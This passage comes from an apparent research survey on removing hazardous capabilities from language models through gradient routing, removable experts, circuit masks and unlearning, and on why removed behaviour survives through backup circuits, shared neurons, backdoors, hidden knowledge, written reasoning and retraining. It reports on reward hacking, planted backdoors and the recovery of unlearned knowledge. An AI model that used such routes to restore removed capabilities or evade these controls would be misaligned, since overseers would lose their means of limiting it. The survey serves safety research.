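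The same pattern held in the 800-million-parameter model, where GRAM, LoRA and filtering performed about equally well. Roland and colleagues then went back to the stories and increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20. Performance on the kept and removed topics still differed clearly, although removal became slightly less effective as each module got less text to learn from.

GRAM did better than LoRA when the researchers switched on several domains together. With all four modules running, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained in that configuration. Adding all four LoRA adapters together made the model worse in every domain. Roland and colleagues do not yet know why.

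GRAM's biggest advantage appeared when half of the training text had no label. The removed domains had a ratio of 0.60 under GRAM, against 0.85 under both filtering and LoRA. Filtering and LoRA have to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the shared weights learn from any virology it contains. Under GRAM, every part of the model runs and learns on unlabelled text, and absorption apparently draws much of the virology into the virology module. But a real classifier would probably miss the least typical hazardous documents, and Roland and colleagues leave open how well GRAM performs when labelling errors are not random.

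### Limits of the GRAM results

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with one run at each of the two largest sizes. As the models grew, their performance on the removed domains fell further behind that of an ordinary model of the same size. The same happened with filtering and LoRA. But the researchers add in their blog post that larger models were still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. Absolute performance matters more for misuse, because someone seeking help with a pathogen benefits from whatever the model can provide, however far it trails a better model.

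The fine-tuning test also simulates a modest attack. It used about half a million tokens from each removed domain, or 1.3% of the domain's training text for the 800-million-parameter model. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or compute to recover part of the capability, even from a filtered model. They used the same amount of data for every model size, so the larger models' resistance may be partly due to the attack being relatively smaller.

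These results all measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a proxy for whether it can help someone carry out a task. They also don't show whether the separation between the core and the modules survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training could strengthen or weaken the separation.

There is some evidence that routing can also reduce cheating learned during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. In this stage, a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results, and it sometimes learns to earn the reward by cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, used an automated monitor to detect cheating. They confined what the model learned from the flagged attempts to an adapter, which they deleted after training. This could prevent even forms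 of cheating that the monitor could not detect, presumably through absorption. The experiments used simple monitors, and according to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the largest model trained by reinforcement learning had 8 billion parameters.

When Anthropic presented GRAM, a method it worked on with the company AE Studio, it said it had not used GRAM in any production model and was not sure it ever would. Nothing the company has announced since appears to change this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

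### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM and selective gradient masking require training a model from scratch, so developers can't apply them to a model they already have. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start with a trained mixture-of-experts model and try to move its hazardous knowledge into new experts that they can delete. They call this method REX (relocating into removable experts). One model they used was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in which each of the 40 layers has 256 experts and routes each token to eight of them.

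They begin by finding the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. For each expert, they calculate

Δ = (how often the router picks it on hazardous text) − (how often it picks it on general text)

In every layer, the method copies the eight experts with the highest Δ, together with the router weights that select them. The copies become the new, removable experts. For biology in Qwen3.5, the method also scales the originals down by half so that they compete less with the copies. Setting the originals to zero would have severely damaged the model's general ability.

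Next, they train the expanded model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the new experts, and general text can update only the original ones. The software also keeps the new experts from running on general text, so the original experts must process it without them. Training no longer reinforces the hazardous knowledge in the original experts, so it should fade. Both kinds of text update the router, while the attention layers and the shared experts stay frozen.

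Two added penalties teach the router to keep the traffic apart. If z is the average share of expert weight that goes to the new experts, the first penalty for Qwen3.5 is

6 · max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text, and 1 · max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

This pushes the share above 75% on hazardous text and below 2% on general text. But even when the average share is small, the router can still pick a new expert and give it little weight. The other penalty therefore applies on general text whenever the highest-scoring new expert comes within 0.1 of the score it would need to be selected.

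Across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, the new experts' share on hazardous biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. In Qwen3.5, the new experts were copies of existing ones, and their learning rate was zero, so they did not change during this stage. The method worked in that model by redirecting tokens to the copies while the originals changed. In Intern-S2, the new experts did learn.

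Finally, they delete the new experts and clean up what remains by applying a light version of RMU to the expert weights in three early layers.

### How much the deletion achieved

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. The table shows accuracy at different stages. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with life-science material removed.

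| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Cleanup of the original, nothing deleted | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned after deletion and cleanup | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
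| Cleanup of the original, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

The full process lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 83.2% to 32.4%. Most of that drop came from the cleanup. Deletion alone lowered accuracy to 62.9%, while cleanup alone lowered it to 41.6%.

Deletion made the capability harder to restore by fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model that had only the cleanup returned to 78.8% accuracy, close to the original, whereas the REX model rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. REX was less durable on Intern-S2, where accuracy rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, but it still had the lowest accuracy after fine-tuning of all the methods that left the model usable.

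The figures of 42.8% and 55.0% apply only to a developer who fine-tunes before releasing the model. Jin and colleagues put the new experts back after the cleanup, fine-tuned the model, and then deleted the new experts again. Any hazardous knowledge that the fine-tuning restored or strengthened could collect in those experts and be deleted with them. Someone who downloads the released model does not have the new experts, and when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model without them, accuracy rose to 63.0% on Qwen3.5 and 64.6% on Intern-S2.

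These two results almost match the accuracy after deletion alone, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the whole cleanup on those models but left the effect of the deletion intact. This would fit with *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which found that most of the unlearning methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. On Gemma 4, part of the cleanup survived. The fine-tuning data contained no life sciences, so an attacker who trained the model on biology papers would presumably recover more.

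To check that the drop did not come just from having fewer experts, Jin and colleagues instead deleted the same number of original experts from Intern-S2, using five random selections, before any cleanup. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio averaged 78.9%, almost unchanged from 79.4%, whereas deleting the new experts lowered it to 64.3%. General knowledge fell by about a point in both cases. This shows that the new experts matter more to biology than typical experts do. A stricter control would have deleted the original experts used most on biology text, to test how much the relocation helped beyond choosing which experts to delete.

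The losses extended beyond dangerous knowledge. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, includes ten biology and health subjects that make up 15% of its questions. Qwen3.5's accuracy on them fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on the other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the biology and health subjects to 72.8%. A hospital probably could not accept the remaining loss, though a bank might. When Jin and colleagues used REX on hacking knowledge instead, Gemma 4's accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, before recovering to 69.9% after fine-tuning.

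Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because hazardous and legitimate biology overlap. Roland and colleagues accept that heavily overlapping capabilities may be impossible to separate.

### Do ordinary experts already separate safe from unsafe requests?

An operator could skip all this training if the router in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model already sent harmful requests to different experts. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) looked for such a split in Mixtral 8x7B, which has 32 layers of eight experts and picks two experts per layer for each token. For each prompt, Siddiky counted how often the router chose each of the 256 experts.

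Harmless and harmful prompts were routed to mostly the same experts. Eighty percent of the routing went to 176 experts on harmless prompts and 174 on harmful ones. A few experts were used more for one kind of prompt, but the comparison included only ten prompts of each kind, so some of those differences may be due to the wording of particular prompts. Siddiky also found that suppressing a few experts made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, although the intact model's refusals varied by about as much between two experiments.

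This agrees with earlier work on the same model, Mixtral, which found that its routing depends more on grammar than on subject. A harmful request can have the same grammar and vocabulary as a harmless one, so an operator has little reason to expect the two to use different experts. Roland and colleagues also cite evidence that learned routers do not reliably separate inputs by subject.

Newer models with more experts may specialise more. Before Jin and colleagues trained the router, the eight experts they copied received 17–27% of the expert weight on hazardous biology text, although they made up only 3% of the experts in a layer of Qwen3.5. However, Jin and colleagues had chosen those eight because the router used them disproportionately for that text. This concentration is a useful starting point for relocation, but barring those experts in the original model would leave most of the usual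 computation running, because most of the weight went to other experts.

### What remains after the cut

Removing a module leaves a model running on unaudited pathways, because nobody has examined the weights that remain, and the operator learns nothing about them from the removal. With all four modules off, the GRAM model in the main test still runs a core of 800 million parameters, as many as the ordinary model in the comparison. REX adds eight experts per layer and then deletes eight, so Qwen3.5 ends with as many experts as it began with and keeps all of its attention layers.

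The remaining parts can also hold some of the capability the developer meant to remove. GRAM's general weights learned directly from about half of the hazardous batches. Qwen3.5 still answered 62.9% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly after the deletion, so the remaining parts still contained a good deal of knowledge about hazardous biology.

Nobody has examined the modules. The developer knows which text trained a module, but not what the module computes or what else it learned. This matters little if the operator deletes the module. But a laboratory with permission to use the virology module would be running 49.2 million unaudited parameters for the model's most sensitive work.

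Like any denylist, this method needs someone to identify the hazard, in this case by labelling training examples. Absorption can extend a module to similar unlabelled cases, as it seems to have done with undetected cheating, but the general weights would still learn any other hazard.

Developers could try to leave less in the shared parts by giving each domain a separate MLP. Roland and colleagues tested DEMix, an earlier design of this kind, on the children's stories. Its compute ratio was 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep, compared with about 0.95 on both for GRAM. They attribute the low ratios to each MLP having to learn basic language from its own text, and there was very little text for the special topics. The modules work because of the shared core, which is also the part an auditor would find hardest to approve.

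An operator could combine the two approaches by deleting the hazardous modules and then restricting the rest of the model with an allowlist. Auditors would not have to examine the deleted modules, but in the main GRAM test the four modules together held only about a fifth of the parameters.

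## Can unwanted behaviour survive through redundant or shared pathways?

Removing the components that produce a behaviour does not always stop it. Another component may take over. A component that auditors approved for harmless work may also contribute to the unwanted behaviour. The model may also rebuild the missing computation by writing out its reasoning, using text that someone supplies, or learning during further training. An allowlist protects much better than a denylist against backup components, but its advantage is smaller against shared components and rebuilding.

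| How the behaviour survives | Under a denylist | Under an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| A backup component takes over | The backup keeps running unless someone has listed it too | The software cuts the backup, unless auditors approved it for other work |
| A useful component also carries the behaviour | The operator has to keep the component or lose its useful function | The component runs because auditors approved it |
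| The model rebuilds the computation | Any unlisted part can contribute | Only approved parts can contribute, but they may be enough |

### A backup that acts only when needed

Suppose component M contributes 1 to an unwanted output. Component K reads M's signal and makes up 80% of any shortfall:

K = 0.8 × max(0, 1 − M)

output = M + K

| Parts cut | M | K | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
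| K | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who cut one part at a time would conclude that K does nothing and that M provides only a fifth of the output, when together they provide all of it. Cutting K has no effect because K is inactive while M works, and cutting M has only a small effect because K then makes up for most of the loss.

A denylist containing only M leaves 80% of the output, while an allowlist that omits both M and K removes all of it, even if nobody has noticed K.

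This protection fails if auditors have approved K for another task. They had no warning because K never contributed to the unwanted output when they examined the full model. Once the mask cuts M, K starts to output 0.8. A mask can therefore activate a function that was inactive during the audit, which is another reason to examine components with the mask in place.

### Backups in real models

The best-documented backups are those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar self-repair, in which later layers compensate for ones that researchers have cut. They called it the Hydra effect.

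Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the name-copying backups take over. When they cut the three main name movers, the margin (the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names) fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise was holding up the margin, they cut the name movers again but kept the backups at their usual outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. In the example above, the equivalent would be deleting M while holding K at 0.

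Some self-repair can happen without a dedicated backup, because a transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. When one contribution disappears, the others can become relatively larger. Gong and colleagues tested this effect by fixing the scale at its normal value. The backup heads still kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling explains only a small part of the self-repair in this case.

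Their method for finding backups compares two measurements of each component u:

growth of u = (effect of cutting u after the main parts are gone) − (effect of cutting u in the full model)

If the effect is the change in output, K's effect in the example grows by 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The subtraction matters because a component that is equally important before and after the cut is not a backup. In a language model, Gong and colleagues measure the change in all the next-token predictions, so they don't need to specify which answer is right.

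On the name-copying task, the method ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. But only 8 of the 141 candidate heads were known backups, so even a good ranking puts some other heads near the top. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup and a component that does nothing can look identical in every measurement of single components in the intact model.

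They then tested whether adding the selected heads made the circuit more complete. They started with a version that included the main name movers but not the backups, and cut the name movers from both this circuit and the full model. The resulting drops in margin differed by 0.47. Adding the method's eight top-ranked heads roughly halved the difference, to 0.24, while with eight random heads it was 0.50. A simpler ranking, based only on effects after the cut, reduced the difference further, to 0.18, but its heads matched the known backups less well.

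The method is less reliable outside this well-studied circuit. Across 12 further tests covering four mechanisms, its rankings agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected completed circuits better than random heads did, but in only five did they beat the next heads known to do the same kind of work, which is a stricter comparison.

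An operator who relies on a denylist would have to cut the known parts, search for components that have become important since, add those to the list and search again, because each cut could activate something else. The operator could stop when the behaviour no longer appeared in tests, but a backup that acts only on untested inputs could remain.

### A behaviour with no compact backup

Researchers do not always find a backup pathway when they look for one. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between living and non-living things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a living thing, such as "engineer", but "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with a non-living one, such as "storm".

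Researchers searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. To reach 85% faithfulness, Qwen 3 needed 1.74% of its edges and the other models needed between 7% and 13%. Each circuit relied on a small core, since cutting just the 20 highest-ranked edges lowered faithfulness below 10% in every model. Cutting other sets of 20 edges from the top 200 did much less damage. In Qwen 3, the most damaging of these sets left faithfulness at 58%.

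Punzo and colleagues then removed each whole circuit and repeated the search in what was left. The best replacement they found, in GPT-2, had a faithfulness of 0.0004. When they removed only the core of 20 edges, no replacement in any model exceeded 0.06.

This is good evidence that these models had no compact backup for the task, but the position of the cut may partly explain the result. The removed circuits included some of the earliest connections in the model, such as the one from the input to the first MLP layer. If a backup in a later layer depends on information from those connections, cutting them would disable it too. Wang and colleagues cut the name movers, which act near the end of their circuit, so the backups still received the information they needed. Punzo and colleagues also accept that a backup could be spread over many edges, or that a search with different data might reveal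 one.

A model can also use different edges for a different version of the same task. Punzo and colleagues found new circuits when the models had to continue the same sentences with proper names instead of common nouns. The edges that each new circuit shared with the original made up only about 40% to 70% of all the edges in either circuit. A denylist based on the first version would leave part of the second circuit running.

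### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A model may also contain several sets of components that can each produce the same result, even if none of them is dormant. Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked whether all the neurons in such a group are necessary and whether different neurons could have the same effect.

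Yavuz used three smaller models and questions that combine two facts. For the *Lion King* riddle, a model has to identify Simba before it can name Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" This pushed the model towards the intermediate answer, Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

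Replacing the values of all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

| Model | Cases where all 12 neurons worked | Cases where separate subsets each worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
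| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model favoured its original answer by only a small margin. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of the 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that threshold after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test.

If an operator wanted to prevent the intermediate answer, cutting one of these subsets could leave another that can produce it. But Yavuz tested what each subset can do when its neurons' values are set artificially, and the model may normally reach an answer differently.

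Researchers have found the same ambiguity in whole circuits. According to Yavuz, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on toy tasks for which they could list every candidate explanation. They generally found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Chen and colleagues found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. One of these circuits used very few edges, but none of those edges was indispensable.

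When several circuits can each produce the same behaviour, a denylist is harder to write because the operator has to find them all. This redundancy can help with an allowlist, because auditors can approve whichever working circuit is easiest to understand and the mask will cut the rest. The approved circuit may not explain how the full model produced the behaviour, but the operator will run only the masked model.

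Yavuz also shows that a common test, setting neurons to zero, can put the wrong neurons on a denylist. Zeroing 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced its margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, which suggested that the 12 held knowledge about capitals. However, replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the values barely changed between questions. The neurons supplied a steady signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city. Cutting them would therefore weaken the model's answers without removing the facts.

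### Components with more than one use

Redundant pathways matter little under an allowlist if all the backups are unlisted, but shared pathways remain a problem because unwanted behaviour can use components the operator has approved. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that in language models, the neurons most important for safety overlapped significantly with those most important for helpfulness, although the neurons for reasoning were distinct. Activating the shared neurons in the pattern associated with helpfulness made the models less safe, while activating them in the pattern associated with safety made the models less helpful.

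A mask determines whether a neuron runs, not what value it takes, so it cannot allow one of these patterns while blocking another. Auditors could approve a neuron after seeing it support safe answers, but on another input the same neuron could take a value that makes an unsafe answer more likely. The researchers also built a detector that uses the safety neurons' activations to predict harmful content before the model writes it. An operator could combine a mask with such a detector to monitor the values of the neurons that the mask allows to run.

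Even a neuron with a clear meaning can serve two purposes. Shone and Dunlap describe one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An auditor could correctly describe the neuron's output, approve it for questions about the Bible, and still leave the model with a component that helps it name a hacking tool. The risk here is trivial, but a more dangerous capability could depend on ordinary components in the same way.

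Shone and Dunlap also found evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts less often than earlier research suggested. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This should make neurons easier to describe, but the rest of the model can still use one clear concept for several purposes, and an audit has to consider those uses too.

Edge masks can separate some pairs of tasks, but not pairs that use the same connections. Two tasks might share connections if both need the model to write "John".

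### Hidden triggers

Shared pathways pose the most serious risk when someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour in the model. One example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Someone who can alter a model's weights or training data can plant one.

Fine-pruning, an early defence against backdoors, removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs and then retrains the network on clean data. The pruning works best when the backdoor uses neurons that do little else. It is much less effective when the backdoor shares neurons with normal tasks, because removing those neurons also damages the network's useful abilities.

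An allowlist has the same strength and weakness. It would normally leave off a neuron that contributes to no approved task, whether or not anyone suspected a backdoor. This would help against an attack that Microsoft researchers demonstrated in a language model. They changed only a handful of dormant neurons, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* (November 2026). But an attacker who expected an allowlist could instead modify neurons that the approved tasks depend on, which the operator would have to keep.

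Ordinary fine-tuning may create this kind of overlap without the attacker planning it. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to have backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons learned in earlier training. If so, a backdoor added late in training may run largely on components that auditors have good reasons to approve.

Finding a simple way to disable an unknown backdoor is also difficult. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used activation steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They first derived the steering vector from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models. This vector worked no better than a random one, and no single change disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A vector derived from the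 trigger worked better, but a defender usually doesn't know the trigger.

These results suggest that knowing a model might have a backdoor is not enough to target the backdoor. They do not show that the backdoors used the same neurons as the model's normal work, because steering affects a model differently from cutting components.

An allowlist may still help when a trigger uses shared neurons, because the model also has to detect the trigger and carry that information to those neurons. If detection depends on components or edges that no approved task needs, the mask will cut them and the trigger will have no effect. But if the whole route from trigger to output uses approved parts, the backdoor can survive. Auditors would then have to discover that these parts also serve the backdoor by examining the parts themselves, without having seen the trigger in their test inputs.

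### Knowledge that training has hidden

A model can appear to have lost a capability that training has only hidden. If an operator applies the mask to a model that has undergone unlearning, the mask could therefore restore the capability.

Shone and Dunlap used WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test with 1,987 questions, to study public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, they scored the models in two ways. In the usual test, which asks for a letter from A to D, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly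 before unlearning.

Most of the methods therefore appear to have hidden the knowledge. Some had in effect created a backdoor triggered by the forbidden subject, so that reading text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's later calculations. According to 凤凰网, these included the methods that looked most successful on the usual test.

Other methods block the right answer near the output, after the model seems to have worked it out in its middle layers. Training had increased the activations of a group of neurons that respond to all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

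In several models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the right answers ranked first again. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, they removed a single direction from the internal signals, and the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

An operator's mask could accidentally have the same effect, because a circuit search on a task such as processing invoices would tend to drop the suppressing neurons, along with refusals. If the approved parts also contain enough of the cybersecurity knowledge, removing those neurons would make that knowledge available again, even if the original model had passed every test for it.

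Researchers can also expose hidden knowledge without looking inside a model. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft Research study in which a model could appear to have forgotten something on standard tests but still reveal it in response to changed questions and strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

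Fine-tuning can provide stronger evidence if the experiment separates recovery from new learning. According to 凤凰网, Deeb and Roger did this in 2024 by fine-tuning models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then testing the models on other such facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning data did not contain the answers, so the models must still have held them.

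*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly concludes from a series of earlier studies that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of fine-tuning by an attacker, and that ordinary models are not organised in a way that makes it easy to remove one capability after training. Removing a GRAM module held up better against fine-tuning than unlearning did.

A mask that cuts the components holding the knowledge has an advantage over unlearning, because a prompt cannot switch those components back on. But they are hard to find. The neurons that change most during unlearning would be poor candidates for a denylist, because they may be the ones that suppress the knowledge.

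### Rebuilding through text

A mask cuts connections within each forward pass, but a language model uses many passes to write an answer. Each pass produces one token, which becomes part of the input to the next. A result from one pass can therefore reach a later pass as text, without using the connection that the mask cut.

Yavuz's two-fact questions show how this could work. The three models answered almost all of the individual questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions that combined them. Their typical mistake was to stop at the intermediate answer. If a mask prevented a model from combining the two facts within a single pass, the model could still write the intermediate answer, that the main character is Simba, then read it and answer the second question using parts approved for simple facts. It would reach the combined answer even though every pass obeyed the mask.

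Written reasoning can replace some missing computations more easily than others. The model may be able to split a long calculation into steps that approved parts can perform. A fact stored only in the missing parts is harder to recover, because the model may have nothing to infer it from. An operator worried about written reasoning being used this way could monitor the steps or limit their number, though a limit would also reduce the model's ability to do legitimate work.

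Text from outside the model can supply missing facts. In the comments on the blog post by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models could learn continually or work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied with the example of a user who gives an advanced model a large amount of text about virology, from which the model derives instructions for a biological weapon. They argued that removal would still help because the user would have to supply the text, perhaps millions of tokens, and pay for the model to process it. The developer of a closed model could also inspect the text and intervene before the model gave dangerous instructions.

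The argument for removal is weaker if the user needs only a short document, or if the model can find the material itself by searching the web. The argument also depends on the operator controlling access to the model, because a user who runs a downloaded copy can supply any text without anyone inspecting it.

An allowlist does not prevent this kind of learning unless it cuts the general abilities the model uses to read and reason, which are often the ones customers want. An auditor who approves a pathway for combining facts in supplied documents may have no way to confine it to harmless subjects.

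### Training with the mask in place

Further training can move a missing function into the approved parts of the model. If the mask stays on during training, no learning signal passes through the cut parts, but the approved parts can still change.

In the earlier example, suppose the mask cuts both M and K. An approved component X contributes w to the output, and w was 0 when auditors examined it. A developer then trains the masked network on examples that call for an output of 1, using

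loss = (1 − w)²

The slope of this loss is −2(1 − w), so with a learning rate of 0.1, each training step adds 0.2(1 − w) to w. This raises w to 0.2 after one step, 0.36 after two and about 0.89 after ten. M and K remain cut throughout, but by the tenth step X does most of what they used to do.

This can happen without the developer intending it. If the missing function would improve the model's predictions on some examples in a dataset of customer conversations, training on that dataset will favour changes to the approved weights that reproduce the function. Components that already do something similar may need only a small change.

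After researchers delete the parts of a model trained to hold an ability, the rest of the model can still learn it. Shilov and colleagues' model relearned biology when fine-tuned on biology text, and GRAM models recovered some of their ability on removed topics. These experiments measured how much ability returned but did not identify which of the remaining components had learned it.

The change would not show in the mask, because the list of active components would be the same before and after training. The operator can prevent the change by freezing the approved weights. If the developer trains them again, the components will differ from the ones the auditors approved.

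## What does it take to verify a pathway?

An allowlist is only as reliable as the original audit, because freezing the approved weights preserves whatever the auditors established. Auditors could accept a plausible description of a circuit, a good score on a sample of inputs, a statistical certificate that limits the risk of a false claim, or a mathematical proof. Researchers have statistically certified claims about small groups of attention heads in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, but have proved claims only about much smaller networks. All of this evidence concerns what a circuit does on a chosen task, so it doesn't rule out the circuit also doing something else.

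| Standard | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The parts appear to do a certain job | The description may not predict what the parts do |
| Measured score | The circuit did the job on a sample of inputs | The sample may have been lucky or too narrow |
| Statistical certificate | The circuit does the job at least as often as stated, with a known risk of error | Rare failures can remain, and users' inputs may differ from the test inputs |
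| Formal proof | The circuit meets a stated condition across a defined set of inputs | Users may send inputs outside the set |

### Descriptions and scores

The people who used SHIFT to correct the profession classifier relied on descriptions of the classifier's features. Auditors can test such descriptions by using them to make predictions. Tigges and colleagues used written descriptions of neurons to estimate how strongly each would fire on each token. The estimates recovered 73% of the maximum recoverable damage from removing a neuron. This result applies only to strong activations.

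In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing, an early systematic way to test a whole explanation at once with a score. A researcher first states what each part of the circuit depends on. If the claim is that one head passes on only which name is repeated, the software replaces that head's output with its output on another sentence that repeats the same name. It simultaneously makes every swap that should be harmless if the explanation is right. A fall in performance means that the explanation has left something out, but the explanation may still be wrong even if performance holds up, because errors can cancel out.

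Scores also depend on luck because they come from a limited number of prompts. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this misleads researchers who accept any circuit that scores above a threshold. It used six models with the architecture of GPT-2 small. When even the best candidate fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, a test on 100 prompts still passed at least one candidate 38% of the time, and a test on 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time. Testing many candidates makes the problem worse because one of them is more likely to get a lucky sample.

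### How a certificate works

Researchers have developed a test for claims of the form "at most k attention heads are enough to carry this answer". The test keeps the risk of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, α.

To test a set of heads on the name-copying task, researchers take two prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so the right answers differ. They run the model on the first prompt but replace the chosen heads' outputs at the last token with those from the second prompt. The test succeeds if the model then gives the second prompt's answer a higher score than the first's. The set is sufficient if the test succeeds more often than a chosen threshold, such as 90% of the time.

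After each test, the software updates a ratio:

evidence = (probability of the results, averaged over all possible networks) / (probability of the results in the best-fitting network for which the claim is false)

The auditor accepts the claim once this ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk. The auditor can look at the ratio after every test and stop at any time without raising the risk above 5%.

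No certificate that is sure to accept a true claim can use fewer tests, on average, than

log(1/α) / D*

D* is the amount of evidence that one test provides, on average, for distinguishing the real network from the most similar network in which the claim would be false. Similarity here depends on how the networks respond to the tests, not on their weights. In symbols,

D* = max_w min_θ′ Σₐ wₐ · D(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ)

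Each a is a kind of test the auditor can run, and wₐ is the share of tests of that kind. Pₐ is the probability distribution of results in the real network, and P′ₐ is the distribution in a network θ′ where the claim is false. D is the KL divergence, which ACDC uses to compare two models' predictions. The auditor chooses the mix of tests that best distinguishes the real network from the most similar network where the claim is false.

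For a claim that some set of heads is sufficient, this reduces to a formula with two numbers, the best set's true success rate p and the threshold τ:

D* = p · ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

With a threshold of 90% and a 5% risk of error, the formula gives these minimum costs:

| True success rate | Minimum average number of tests |
|---|---|
| 99% | 42 |
| 95% | 179 |
| 91% | about 5,200 |
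| 90.1% | about 540,000 |

When a pathway's success rate is close to the threshold, halving the gap between them means certification takes about four times as many tests. Auditors can avoid much of this testing by claiming a slightly lower success rate. For a set of heads that succeeds 91% of the time, lowering the threshold to 85% reduces the minimum from about 5,200 tests to 186.

When D* is zero, no number of tests can establish the claim. This can happen if auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs. He and colleagues built two tiny networks that computed the same outputs from the same inputs in different ways. Behavioural tests at the delay where the outputs matched gave no evidence of which network was running. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Auditors therefore need access to a model's internals to verify a pathway.

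### Certifying circuits in working models

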